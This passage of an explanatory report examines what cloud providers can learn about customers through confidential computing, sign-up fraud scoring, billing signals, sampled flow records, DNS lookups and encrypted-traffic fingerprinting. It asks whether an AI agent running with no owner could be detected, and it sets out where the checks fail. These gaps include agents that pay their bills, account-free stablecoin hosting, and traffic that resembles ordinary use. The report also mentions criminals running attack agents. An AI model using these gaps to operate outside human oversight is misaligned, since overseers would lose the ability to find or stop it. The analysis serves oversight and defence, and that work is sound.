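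The service sends its findings to the customer's security console, so in that sense it produces customer telemetry, even though Google's own software does the inspection. An unowned agent would be unlikely to buy a subscription to a service that inspects it. Google says automated systems process the memory and disk copies and analyse only what they need to detect threats.

According to Google's documentation, the scanner does not support confidential machines because their memory is encrypted. When Google announced the preview, it promised that the service would never process memory from confidential nodes. The scanner also excludes machines with Arm-based processors and covers Windows poorly, and its disk scan cannot read disks encrypted with keys that the customer supplies or manages.

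The service can also scan AWS machines for malware if a customer on Google's Enterprise tier turns this on, but it scans only their disks. Memory scanning depends on Google's own hypervisor, so Google cannot offer it in other companies' clouds.

Customers therefore have to choose between keeping the host out of their memory and letting it search that memory for intruders. The scanner also shows that Google's hypervisor can read the memory of ordinary machines. For those machines, the limit on what Google reads comes from its contracts and internal controls.

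### What stays visible

All three designs leave the provider with the measurements it needs to run the service. Even the host of a confidential machine has to start it, allocate its memory and processor time, and carry its data to and from disks and the network. The table shows what the provider can see from outside the machine. Its usage entries for confidential machines are inferred from these tasks.

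| What the provider might see | How it would see it | Ordinary hypervisor | AWS Nitro | Confidential machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The order to create the machine | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Size | The machine type in the order | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Run time | Records of starts and stops | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Processor use | Processor time given to the machine | Visible | Visible | Visible as a total |
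| Disk and network volume | Counts of data passing through the provider's equipment | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Memory contents | Reading the machine's memory from the host | Readable; contracts and internal controls limit use | No operator command can read them; the customer still relies on AWS's hypervisor | Encrypted against the host; side channels and physical attacks remain possible |

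## What do sign-up checks, payments and bills reveal about a customer?

Neither Nitro nor encrypted memory hides who opened an account or how they pay for it. Providers need this information to collect payment, so they have some of it for nearly every customer, including those whose machines they cannot see into. They use it mainly to find people who will run up a bill and leave without paying.

### What the sign-up form collects

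Besides her name, billing address and card number, the bookseller entered an email address and a phone number when she opened her account. Her internet address showed her rough location and the network she was using, such as a home broadband provider's or a university's. Her browser sent details such as its version, language, time zone and screen size. A company can combine these details into a device fingerprint, a pattern distinctive enough for it to recognise the same computer when it returns.

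The provider has simple ways to test some of these. It can email a link or text a code, which shows that somebody can read messages sent there. It can ask the card's bank to approve a small charge, which shows that the card exists and the bank expects to honour it. Neither check shows who is signing up. Banks go further with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify who a customer is, usually against an official document. Cloud sign-up normally has no such step, although the US government set out to require a version of it for foreign customers, as Heim and colleagues describe.

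A card number or email address is more useful to a fraud team that knows how it has been used before. A payment company has an advantage because it sees the same card at many businesses. Stripe, which processes payments for online sellers, offers a fraud tool called Radar. Lin and Wang write in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe can see whether somebody has used a card for free trials before and whether the later charge succeeded. It can often tell from a card's number that it is a virtual card, one that exists only as a number, and it knows whether an email domain is new or temporary. Stripe's *Free trial abuse* adds to these signals prepaid cards, a card from one country used from an internet address in another, and one card used for several sign-ups in quick succession.

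Most of the detail here comes from Stripe, whose published examples are AI and software companies rather than the big clouds. Google Cloud's privacy notice doesn't list the fraud patterns Google looks for.

### How a risk score combines the signals

Any of these signals can have an innocent cause. The bookseller might open her account from a hotel abroad, or she might have bought the shop's web domain that morning. A risk score therefore weighs the signals together, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

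Suppose that one sign-up in six is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 5 before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose that 30% of fraudulent sign-ups use a brand-new email domain and 10% of honest ones do. A new domain then triples the odds. If the card's country fails to match the internet address in 20% of fraudulent sign-ups and 5% of honest ones, a mismatch multiplies the odds by four. A sign-up with both has odds of 12 to 5, a probability of about 71%. (The multiplication assumes that the two signals are independent within each group. A trained model can learn from past cases how far they overlap.)

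Evidence can also lower the score. If the bookseller's long-established domain is half as common among fraudsters as among honest customers, and a clean card record like hers is a tenth as common, her odds of being a fraudster fall to 1 to 100.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all accounts that are of the kind the check is looking for. If only one sign-up in 1,000 were fraudulent, the same two warning signs would give odds of fraud of 12 to 999, or a probability of about 1.2%. A company that refused everyone with both signs would then turn away more than 80 honest customers for each fraudster.

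A scoring model also needs past cases with known outcomes. Payment fraud provides many, because a provider can label an account once a charge fails or a cardholder complains.

### What follows from a high score

The simplest response is to refuse the account. A company may send doubtful applications to a person, who can ask for documents or an explanation. Stripe also advises software companies to validate the payment method properly, limit trial customers' access to valuable features, and cap each account's usage.

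Cloud providers can ask for a deposit or payment in advance, and AWS's customer agreement allows it to bill a suspicious account more often than monthly. Providers also set quotas on how many machines of each type an account may run. New accounts commonly start with a low quota for graphics processors, sometimes zero for the most powerful, and customers have to request more. The quota limits how much computing a fraudster can use before the first bill, and the request gives the provider a reason to ask what the machines are for.

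An AI agent that runs its own model on rented GPUs would probably have to make such a request, but one that runs on a small server and sends its questions to a model company might never need to.

Manual review has become less reliable as forged identities have improved. According to Microsoft's latest annual report on digital threats, summarised in Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), AI removes four signs that used to expose impostors: forged documents that looked wrong, writing that read like a second language, an accent in an interview, and almost no online presence.

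### How much fraud these checks stop

The companies' figures are hard to interpret. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* says that between April 2024 and April 2025 the company blocked about 1.6 million bot sign-up attempts an hour and stopped $4 billion in attempted fraud. Both figures are company-wide, and the $4 billion includes scams aimed at Microsoft's customers, so neither shows how much fraud Azure faces. Practical 365, a site for people who manage Microsoft software, cites Microsoft's count of 15.9 billion requests to create accounts in the first half of 2025, with more than 90% from bots. That would be over 3 million bot requests an hour, about twice the number Microsoft said it blocked, but the periods differ and the counts may measure different things. Neither measures how many bots got through.

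Stripe's figures are closer to the subject because they concern companies that sell computing. Roberts (2026), in *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking...*, reports Collison's claim that thieves make up one in six new sign-ups at AI firms. The thieves want tokens, the units in which AI companies meter the use of their models, to resell or use for their own schemes. Stripe's website instead says that one in six registrations at AI companies comes from a bad actor Stripe already knows, which would leave out fraudsters it has never seen before.

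Lin and Wang report 6.2 times as many abusive free trials between November 2025 and February 2026. Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, told Roberts in May 2026 that trial abuse had "more than doubled" in six months. Both figures may be right for their own periods. But Lin and Wang count the abuse that Stripe's models detected, so their figure could have risen partly because the models improved.

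Lin and Wang report that Radar blocked more than 550,000 high-risk trials at four AI companies in two months, saving them an estimated $4.4 million, or about $8 a trial. Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* reports a later figure of 3.3 million risky sign-ups blocked at eight companies in one month.

Stripe claims 95% precision for its blocking of free trials, meaning that 95 of every 100 trials it blocks are fraudulent. If this held for the 550,000 blocked trials, Radar would have turned away about 27,500 honest people. The claim is hard to check because nobody can see whether a blocked customer would have paid. Stripe sells the tool and reported these numbers itself.

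One company's experience supports the claim that fraudulent sign-ups are a real problem. Roberts reports that after a Stripe client blocked fraudulent accounts, the share of its prospective customers who became paying customers rose from one in 25 to one in three. If the number of paying customers stayed the same, the company had been getting 22 fraudulent sign-ups for every three legitimate ones. Stripe chose this example, and Roberts's article includes a note that the figure is not industry-wide.

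### What the bill adds later

Cloud providers usually sell on credit. The bookseller's machine runs all month and AWS charges her card afterwards, so a customer whose account looked fine at sign-up can still fail to pay. The table lists the main warning signs and when the provider sees each one.

| Signal | When it appears | Innocent cause | Worrying cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden growth in use | Within hours | A successful product; a programming mistake | A thief using the account; a customer who plans to leave before the bill |
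| Failed charge | On the billing date | An expired card | A cancelled or stolen card |
| Unpaid balance | After the due date, growing each month | A slow accounts department; a business in trouble | A customer who never meant to pay |
| Chargeback | Often weeks after the payment | A purchase the cardholder forgot | The real owner of a stolen card objecting |

A chargeback is a payment that the cardholder's bank takes back from the seller after a complaint. It is strong evidence because a person with a financial interest has looked at the charge and rejected it, but it arrives after the other evidence.

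A growing bill is the earliest warning sign, but also the weakest. If the bookseller's bill rose from $10 to $4,000 overnight, a thief might have her password, or a newspaper might have praised her shop. It helps that the provider can see which machines the account ordered and where the orders came from, but healthy businesses also grow suddenly.

Sands told Roberts that thieves use AI agents to exhaust a trial's tokens within minutes, before an employee can look into it. A monthly bill comes too late to stop this, so Stripe wants companies to score customers at sign-up and again during use. Stripe's *Defend against customer abuse, from sign-up to usage* describes the later stage as spotting customers who run up computing or storage bills before they can leave without paying.

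Cloud companies' tools for detecting unusual spending mostly alert the customer. AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection, for example, compares an account's spending with its earlier pattern and alerts the account holder. This helps a company whose engineer has left an expensive machine running, or a customer whose password has been stolen. But if the customer is the fraudster, or an agent with no owner, the alert goes to the party that caused the spending.

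Stripe mentions AI companies that discovered trial abuse only when their own cloud spending jumped. In such a case, the cloud provider would have seen an established customer buying more and paying for it. The AI company could tell something was wrong because it knew how many paying users it had.

### Charles O. Parks III

A fraud prosecution in New York shows what two large providers knew about one customer and what they did with that information. Between January and August 2021, Charles O. Parks III of Omaha, Nebraska, obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing and used it to mine nearly $1 million worth of cryptocurrency, by running calculations that a currency's network rewards with new coins. Prosecutors called this cryptojacking, which is mining without permission on computers that someone else owns or pays for. Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. In August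 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to give up $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. The court left the amount of restitution to be decided later.

The prosecutors did not name the providers. According to DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme*, the indictment describes one as a Seattle company that lost $2.5 million and the other as a company in Redmond, Washington, that lost more than $969,000. The trade publication infers that they were AWS and Microsoft.

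Both companies asked Parks about questionable data usage and growing unpaid balances, and he deflected the questions. (SecurityWeek, reporting on the indictment, says that he did not respond to them.) He also persuaded the companies to give him higher levels of service, and the 2024 announcement of the charges, *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme*, adds that they let him defer his bills. He told one provider that he was building an online training company to serve 10,000 students at once, but neither the company nor the students existed.

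The indictment also alleges that Parks opened five accounts at one provider under various names, according to Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*. The provider allegedly suspended accounts for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity", and twice he was using a new one within a day. Parks admitted one count of wire fraud, so not every detail of the indictment became a finding.

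In this case, the provider saw the debts in its billing records and suspended accounts because of them. The losses still grew because staff accepted explanations they could not check from the bill, and because a person whose account was suspended could return. The provider could have checked the story about students against its network records, since ten thousand students would have connected from many places.

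Parks's figures also explain why this kind of fraud eventually reaches the billing department. He used about $3.60 worth of computing, at the providers' valuation, for each dollar he mined. The scheme was profitable only if he didn't pay for the computing, so an unpaid bill was certain to follow.

### PurpleUrchin

The PurpleUrchin crypto mining campaign spread its costs over so many accounts that no single bill stood out. Sysdig, a cloud security company, uncovered it in October 2022. TechRadar's *Free cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining* gives Sysdig's first count as more than 30 accounts at GitHub, which hosts software projects, about 2,000 at Heroku, which runs customers' applications, and 900 at Buddy, a service for testing and releasing software. Computer Weekly's *Cyber gang abused free trials to exploit public cloud CPU resources* describes a group based in South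 Africa that used free trials and introductory offers and left without paying.

The true number of accounts was much higher. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined more than 250 gigabytes of the group's data and counted more than 130,000 accounts on various platforms, 100,723 of them at Heroku (*PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, January 2023). At its peak in November 2022, the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute. Unit 42 traced the group's activity back to August 2019, three years before Sysdig discovered it.

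One of the largest unpaid balances that Unit 42 found was $190. It suspects that others were larger, but gives no total. An average loss of $5 across the 130,000 accounts would come to $650,000, but a billing team would be unlikely to pursue a single $5 debt.

A fraud team has to compare accounts with each other as well as score them one at a time. Several thousand new customers who arrive at a steady pace, share technical traits and all do the same work look very different from several thousand unrelated customers. Device fingerprints and records of one card used for several sign-ups help the team find such groups.

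No single platform saw the whole of PurpleUrchin either. A payment company or an outside researcher can sometimes connect the activity across platforms, and providers can tell each other about fraudsters, as AWS's privacy notice allows. Kelly Bissell, who runs Microsoft's anti-fraud work, says in *Cyber Signals* that technology companies must share information about cybercrime as well as protect their own customers.

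### Sellers that ask for no account

Some sellers of computing don't require customers to sign up. Conway Cloud, which drew attention in February 2026, rents out Linux servers and access to AI models for payment in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* says that it requires no account, KYC check or human registration. Its intended customers are AI agents. Conway also publishes a template for such an agent, called the Automaton, which regularly checks the balance of its own wallet, spends less when the money runs low and stops when it runs out.

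Nobody outside the project seems to have established how many such agents exist. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports an interview in which the founder, Sigil Wen, claimed that thousands were already running on their own and that some used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. Bankless, a crypto news site sympathetic to the experiment, says nobody has yet verified whether Conway Cloud works at meaningful scale. It also reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects to agents running without meaningful oversight as a step in the wrong direction.

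Conway builds on x402, a payment standard from the crypto company Coinbase. Cloudflare, which helps run many websites' connections, explains the exchange in its developer documentation:

1. The customer's program asks the seller for something, such as a file or the use of a tool.
2. The seller replies with a "payment required" message that gives the price and where to send it.
3. The program pays in stablecoins and repeats the request with signed proof of payment.
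4. The seller verifies the payment, sometimes through an outside service, and returns what the program asked for along with a receipt.

Circle, the company that issues the stablecoin USDC, sums up the principle as "Payment is the authentication".

Such a seller can still record which wallet paid, how much and when, and the internet address that each request came from. The payment also appears on a blockchain, a public ledger. A seller of servers also knows the size of the machine and how long it ran, and could take the same resource measurements as any other host. If one wallet pays for six servers over a year, the seller can link all six. Investigators might then trace the wallet's money back to an exchange that checked the buyer's identity when it sold the coins.

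But much of what a fraud team uses is missing, including the name, the card and its history. Most of the later warnings are missing too, because the customer pays before receiving anything and has no card issuer to reverse the payment. A seller paid this way risks little from a bad customer, so it has little commercial reason to ask who the customer is. Roberts describes a related idea as a possible answer to token theft, in which customers stream stablecoin payments as they use an AI service. This might well work, but it protects the seller by removing the need for information that would identify the buyer.

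A reseller would also stand between its customers and any larger cloud whose machines it rented. The larger provider would have a single account in the reseller's name and a record that its bill was paid.

AWS has a more conventional form of agent payment. BlockEden.xyz's *AWS Hands AI Agents a Wallet* (2026), a post by a blockchain company, describes agents that pay through x402 within a budget set by the person who authorised them. That person has approved the spending, though the merchant may know nothing about them.

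### A customer who pays

Nearly all the checks above test for a customer who will not pay or who is using someone else's identity. An unowned agent with its own money may do neither, in which case its charges go through and no cardholder reports a stolen card to the bank.

Sign-up checks might still stop the agent by accident. If it opened its own account with a card provider, it would have a new email address, no payment history and a browser running on a server. A fraud model could reasonably treat all of these as signs of fraud. Bot checks are more direct because they test whether a program is filling in the form, as it would be here. A provider could well refuse the agent after mistaking it for an ordinary thief.

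This protection is getting weaker, because companies now want some programs as customers. Stripe advertises that Radar can block fraudulent automated payments "without disrupting legitimate agentic commerce", meaning purchases an AI agent makes for someone. Fraud tools separate good programs from bad ones by estimating whether the payment is likely to be stolen or to fail, not by checking whether there is a person behind the program.

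Sign-up checks also happen only when an account is opened, so they can't show that its owner later abandoned it. If a real person opened the account with a real card, ran an agent on it and walked away years later, the first sign would be a failed charge. If the agent had arranged to pay the bills, no charge would fail.

Training a model to detect accounts with nobody behind them would require known examples of such accounts. Unpaid bills and complaints provide examples of payment fraud, but an agent that pays its bills would produce neither. Each payment would be further evidence that it was a good customer, and a provider that raises quotas for reliable payers might eventually offer it more machines.

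## What does network traffic reveal when its contents are encrypted?

Encryption hides the contents of nearly all network traffic, such as the web pages a bookseller's server sends to shoppers or the messages an AI agent's server exchanges with a model company. It can't hide the destination, because the provider's equipment needs an address on every packet (the small unit in which networks carry data) to deliver it. The provider can therefore record whom a machine communicates with, when, and how much.

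### What a flow record contains

Providers usually keep this information as flow records, which routers write in a few standard formats. Cloudflare says its monitoring service accepts formats including NetFlow, IPFIX and sFlow. IANA, which keeps the internet's official code registers, defines the fields of IPFIX. *IPFIX IEs*, a list from the network equipment maker Juniper, includes every field in the invented record below, which the bookseller's server might leave after sending a shopper a page of book covers.

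| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Source address and port | The shop's server, port 443 |
| Destination address and port | A home broadband connection, port 50112 |
| Protocol | TCP, the usual one for web traffic |
| TCP flags | The marks with which two computers open, acknowledge and close a connection |
| Packets and bytes | 310 packets, 412,000 bytes |
| Start and end | 14:02:11 to 14:02:48 |

A computer uses a port number to determine which of its programs should receive the data. Port 443 is standard for encrypted web traffic, port 22 for remote login and port 25 for mail between servers, so the port usually indicates the type of service. One of Azure's documented record formats also includes the number of the larger network that the source address belongs to. The record in the table doesn't show which books the shopper looked at.

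### One packet in 4,096

Large clouds collect these records at the routers that connect their data centres to each other and to the internet. These routers carry too much traffic to record every packet, so they record a sample. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript of a talk by AWS staff published by Kazuya, gives an average daily peak of 12 billion packets a second, though the transcript may contain errors. Recording one packet in 4,096 would reduce that peak to about 3 million a second.

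Suppose an agent's server sends 200,000 packets a day. If the provider records one packet in 4,096, it records about 49 of them on average. Chance moves that count by about 7 either way, so the provider could still estimate the agent's daily traffic to within about 15%. By comparison, a flood of a million packets sent to knock a website offline leaves about 244 in the record.

Sampling misses almost all short connections. An exchange of 20 packets has about one chance in 200 of appearing in the record. The provider would know the agent's main contacts but would probably miss a website the agent visited once.

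Both the agent and the flood appear in the record, but only the flood is unusual. The agent's 49 packets arrive about once every half hour. If the flood lasts two minutes, it adds about 122 packets to the record each minute, from a machine that normally adds almost none. A popular video site might add just as many, so detection systems usually look for a jump from a machine's own past traffic rather than a large total.

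### Two sets of flow records

Customers can also get their own flow records. Microsoft's *Virtual network flow logs* describes an Azure feature that, once the customer turns it on, records every flow through their virtual network at one-minute intervals. An engineer can use these logs to find out which machine contacted a suspicious address, but only if logging was on at the time.

The logs are customer telemetry, but Azure's own platform collects them, so Microsoft could count every flow even on the networks of customers who never enabled logging. It probably samples to save money and storage.

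Microsoft says that Azure's core routers collect sampled IPFIX data, which consists of packet headers (the part of a packet that contains the addresses). Microsoft holds this data and uses machine-learning models to search it for malicious traffic. Customers receive the resulting alerts in Defender for Cloud, a security product. Defender for Cloud can raise these alerts only for machines that have a public internet address or sit behind a load balancer that has one.

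### What domain-name lookups add

Before a program can connect to a company's server, it has to look up the numerical address behind the company's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The lookup can reveal more than the connection that follows, because many websites may share one address and a flow record contains the address but not the name.

In 2024, AWS described how it uses DNS lookups to find malicious domains. It sees up to 200 trillion DNS requests a day in a single region. An internal neural network called Mithra gives a daily reputation score to every domain name queried within AWS. Mithra works on a graph with 3.5 billion points and 48 billion links between them, so that it can judge a new domain by its connections before anyone has reported it. AWS says Mithra identifies an average of 182,000 new malicious domains a day, sometimes months before they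 appear on other companies' lists. AWS hasn't published an error rate alongside these claims.

Reputation is useful for finding an infected server that contacts the criminals who control it. It doesn't help with an agent that looks up only a model company, a payment service and a few news sites, because these all have good reputations. AWS would be able to tell from the lookups that the machine uses a language model, but the bookseller's server would make the same lookups if she added a chat assistant to her website.

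An employer can learn more by monitoring its staff's computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved AI agents on company machines, suggests looking for a program that looks up the address of a language-model service and then starts a shell. This sequence is much closer to what an agent does than the lookup alone. But detecting it requires software inside the machine that can see which program made the lookup and what it did next, so a cloud provider outside the virtual machine sees only the lookup.

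### What flow records caught in 2013

*The Dark Menace* (Miao, Potharaju and colleagues, 2015) is the most detailed public study of outbound abuse (harmful traffic sent from a customer's machine to others), but its data is old. It analysed more than 200 terabytes of flow records from a large cloud provider, covering May, November and December 2013. The records come from dozens of routers at the edge of more than ten data centres, sampled at a rate of one packet in 4,096. The paper doesn't name the provider, but two of its four authors worked for Microsoft, so it was probably Azure.

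They looked for nine types of attack with four tests:

- **Volume.** A sudden rise in traffic suggests a flood. The alarm went off when a minute's traffic exceeded the recent average by 100 sampled packets, or about 7,000 real packets a second.
- **Spread.** A machine that suddenly contacts many others on a mail or login port may be sending spam or guessing passwords. The thresholds were 20 addresses in a minute's sample for spam and 10 for password guessing.
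- **Signature.** Some scanning tools send packets with combinations of flags that the rules of TCP forbid, so a single sampled packet is enough.
- **Contacts.** The machine communicates with an address on a list of known malicious hosts.

The nine types were three kinds of flood, DNS reflection, spam, password guessing, attacks on databases, port scans and contact with malicious web hosts. (In DNS reflection, the attacker forges the victim's address on a request so that the replies flood the victim. A port scan checks which services a machine offers.)

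Outbound attacks made up 64.9% of all the attacks found, but only 0.11% of the public addresses assigned to customers' services sent one on an average day. The agent in the earlier example would have had to send about two days' traffic in one minute to reach the volume threshold.

Miao and colleagues checked their results against 129 reports of outbound attacks that the provider had logged after outsiders complained. Their tests had detected 108 of these (83.7%), including all 55 reports of spam and 27 of the 34 reports of password guessing. They missed all 14 reports of malware hosting and phishing (fake websites that collect passwords). Such activity is hard to detect from flow records because a visit to a fake website looks the same as a visit to a real one.

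The comparison measures missed attacks better than false alarms. The reports covered only attacks that somebody outside had complained about, so a detection without a report might have been a real attack or a false alarm. Miao and colleagues set high thresholds to avoid false alarms and manually checked a small random sample. They acknowledge that some detections may have been crowds of real visitors or badly configured programs.

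In one case, traffic records revealed spam through the spread of its destinations. Hundreds of addresses sent it to thousands of mail servers in a single day. About 98% of the senders were new, and account records showed that most were free trial accounts, which the security team quickly shut down. Each sent spam for about an hour, then stopped for about five hours.

In the second case, 85 outside computers spent more than a week trying to guess the remote-login password of a long-inactive address. On the eighth day, the machine at that address began flooding 491 other sites, and it continued for more than two days. A reader of the flow records can infer a likely break-in from this sequence without seeing a password or a command. The paper therefore suggests analysing inbound and outbound traffic together.

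The detection systems of the time took about five minutes to recognise a flood, but an outbound flood typically neared full strength within one minute. Most types of attack had a median duration of less than ten minutes.

Microsoft later published its own breakdown of outbound attacks from Azure, according to eWeek. Contact with malicious addresses made up 41%, password guessing against Windows remote login 25.5%, spam just over 20%, and floods 7.6%. The categories are similar, but the proportions depend on how each team counts an attack.

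### What providers do with the signals now

Some defences against outbound abuse act on the traffic without identifying an attacker. The provider in Miao and colleagues' study limited each virtual machine's outbound bandwidth and shut down machines that misbehaved. It could also cap the number of emails a machine sent, and it stopped traffic with forged source addresses from leaving its network. Forged addresses are easy to catch there because the provider can compare them with the addresses it assigned.

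Tracing a forged address to a more distant source requires help from each network along the path. Some searches take minutes if the other networks answer quickly, but Amazon describes one by AWS engineer Tom Scholl that lasted more than a month. It ended after Scholl helped another network isolate the provider that served the attackers, and a firewall filter cut off that provider's infrastructure.

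AWS has published the most about its detection systems. Its MadPot network consists of decoy computers that imitate vulnerable servers. The decoys have no customers, so nobody has an ordinary business reason to connect to them. An attempt to break into one is therefore much better evidence of malicious activity than an odd traffic pattern on a normal server. AWS said in 2023 that scanners found a new decoy within about 90 seconds and that attempts to exploit it began three minutes later on average. The decoys recorded more than 100 million potential threats a day, of which AWS classified about 500,000 as malicious.

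They also run captured malware in isolation, which can reveal the servers that control a botnet, a network of infected machines under one attacker's command. In one case, AWS blocked the control servers' addresses so that infected customer machines could not join the botnet's floods, and notified the companies hosting the servers and the domain name. The control servers were offline in less than 48 hours. AWS says it stopped more than 1.3 million botnet-driven outbound floods in the first quarter of 2023. When it is confident enough, AWS can disconnect an attacker's machines from its network.

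Sonaris, AWS's tool for analysing harmful traffic, draws on more than 200 billion events a minute, which AWS says include the summarised metadata it uses to run its services. It mainly targets scanning aimed at AWS customers rather than attacks from them. To measure its effect, AWS placed one group of decoys behind the protection and left another exposed. In September 2024, the protected decoys received 83% fewer abuse attempts than the exposed ones. This is a better test than counting blocked connections, although AWS designed both the tool and the decoys.

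AWS reported in 2025 that over twelve months it had helped prevent more than 4 million attempts to infect 315,000 virtual machines with malware. It describes some of this work as probabilistic "because we never see inside customer workloads", and says it does not act on ambiguous detections because a mistake could break a customer's system. An agent that merely behaves oddly would probably produce an ambiguous detection. According to Kazuya's transcript, AWS often slows traffic instead of blocking it even for addresses on its lists of known attackers, because home routers that criminals have taken over still carry their owners' traffic.

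Smaller hosts often depend on someone else to detect the problem. Amazon says AWS asked more than 2,500 hosting companies and domain registrars to take down over 80,000 hosts and domains in twelve months. Large clouds also detect attacks from one another. Microsoft's *Best Practices to protect your Azure deployment against “cloud drive-by” attacks* says that virtual machines at other cloud companies frequently attack Azure, probably after intruders have taken them over. In Miao and colleagues' study, an outside complaint also prompted the security team to investigate the customer's profile and payments, connecting network records with account records that the team might otherwise have had no reason to open.

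All of these systems look for harm to other computers or contact with parties already known to cause it. The same kind of address matching can find connections to mining pools, the servers that coordinate cryptocurrency miners.

### How an encrypted answer leaks through its size

Full packet sequences contain far more information than flow records, and traffic from language models is especially revealing. A model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready so the user can read along. Encryption hides the characters in each message but adds only a constant to its length.

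Suppose a model writes "The book is rare" in four tokens of 3, 5, 3 and 5 characters (spaces included), and the service adds 100 characters of packaging to each. An observer sees messages of 103, 105, 103 and 105 characters and can subtract 100 from each to get the token lengths. A huge number of sentences fit those four lengths, but far fewer texts fit the lengths from a long answer. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that an earlier team used this leak to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

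In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tried to recognise the topic of a question without reconstructing any text. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each to a model 100 times. For comparison, they used 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the size and timing of the encrypted replies and trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering conversations, holding back a fifth of the phrasings for testing.

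They repeated this with 28 models. On 17 of them, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines finding the target conversations with avoiding false alarms. Packet sizes alone were usually enough. Google's Gemini models and Amazon's Nova models leaked less, with scores between 71% and 84%. Google sent tokens in large batches, which may explain its lower scores, but Amazon mostly did not.

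For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or project that an observer could find 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms (100% precision), even if there were 10,000 other conversations for each target. They warn that this extrapolates from the test set. For several models, the projected precision drops straight from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half of the targets. A single false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations, a fifth of the Quora questions, would produce this drop. The 100% figure therefore appears to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a few thousand attempts, which is too few to establish how it would perform at 10,000 to one.

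The experiment shows that the traffic reveals a lot about the topic, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could search a whole network for a rare topic.

Model companies have since reduced the leak. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying them in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Several other companies declined or did not reply. All the published results predate the fixes. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each message, as Cloudflare had already done after the earlier research. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, this padding reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Batching five tokens together or inserting dummy packets had similarly modest effects on another hard-to-protect model, but batching worked much better on most models. McDonald and Bar Or think padded traffic probably no longer poses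 a practical risk under current techniques, but that later methods could change this.

A cloud provider couldn't carry out this analysis with ordinary flow records, which combine all the packets of a connection into totals. Sampling also misses most packets. If one packet in 4,096 is sampled, there is about an 88% chance that none of the 500 packets in an answer will be recorded. The provider would have to capture every packet to and from a machine it already suspected.

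### Can traffic identify an AI agent?

Agents leave larger patterns in encrypted traffic than chatbots do because they repeat a cycle of request, action and result many times. A coding agent waiting for tests to finish pauses at different points from an agent reading web pages. Researchers have begun to treat these timing patterns as fingerprints.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) presents a method called AgentPrint for identifying which agent a user is talking to. An observer collects examples of encrypted traffic between users and known agents, cuts each connection into time slices of fixed length, and learns each agent's pattern from metadata alone. The observer can then identify those agents in new traffic. AgentPrint has an F1 score of 0.866 out of 1, a measure that accounts for both missed and wrong identifications. Arbitrary questions often produce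 generic exchanges without a clear fingerprint, so identification depends on an agent's tasks as well as its software.

*Detecting Shadow AI* also describes a large benchmark in which classifiers identified the model behind encrypted traffic with 97.7% balanced accuracy, the average success rate across the categories. One agent's traffic sometimes also revealed its task. JA3 and JA4 fingerprinting examines the opening messages of an encrypted connection, which differ according to the software library that sent them. But an agent may use the same library as thousands of ordinary programs.

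These methods could help a provider examine one suspicious machine. Searching a whole cloud is harder because even a low error rate produces many false alarms when agents are rare. Suppose a classifier missed 2.3% of machines running agents and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. If one machine in 1,000 ran an agent, a search of a million machines would flag 977 that ran agents and about 23,000 that didn't, so about 4% of the alarms would be right. The classifier would probably do worse on real traffic, which changes with every software update.

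AgentPrint also studied connections between an agent and the person using it. An unowned agent might have no such connection, so an observer would have to look at its traffic with the model company and with the websites it uses. If the agent ran its own model on rented GPUs, it would make no calls to a model company. The provider might see one very large download when the model arrived, but many customers download models.

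A more basic problem is that a fingerprint identifies software, not whom the software works for. Two copies of the same agent program could send nearly identical traffic even if one works for a travel agency and the other for nobody.

The recipient of a message can learn much more than the network carrying it. AWS says that between October 3 and November 5, 2026, its decoys captured requests from AI agents that criminals were running on ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing security with AI. The requests, which were addressed to the decoys, included the agents' operating memory from the attacks. An agent that attacks nobody would have little reason to contact a decoy.

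### Which behaviour stands out

The table compares each kind of behaviour with the ordinary activity that most resembles it. The judgements in the last column assume that the provider has sampled flow records and domain lookups but cannot see the contents of the traffic.

| Behaviour | What the provider would see | Ordinary activity that looks similar | Can flow data separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
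| Flooding a website | A jump in packets a minute | A successful sale or a faulty program | Usually, if the flood is large |
| Guessing passwords or scanning | Many new destinations on login ports, or illegal flags | A company managing its own servers | Usually |
| Sending spam | Connections to many mail servers | A newsletter | Often, with help from account records |
| Taking orders from a botnet | Contact with a known control server | A security researcher's test | Yes, if the address is already on a list |
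| Hosting a phishing site | Visitors to a website | Any small website | No |
| Using a language model | Repeated connections to a model company | A shop's chat assistant | It shows the use of a model, not the purpose |
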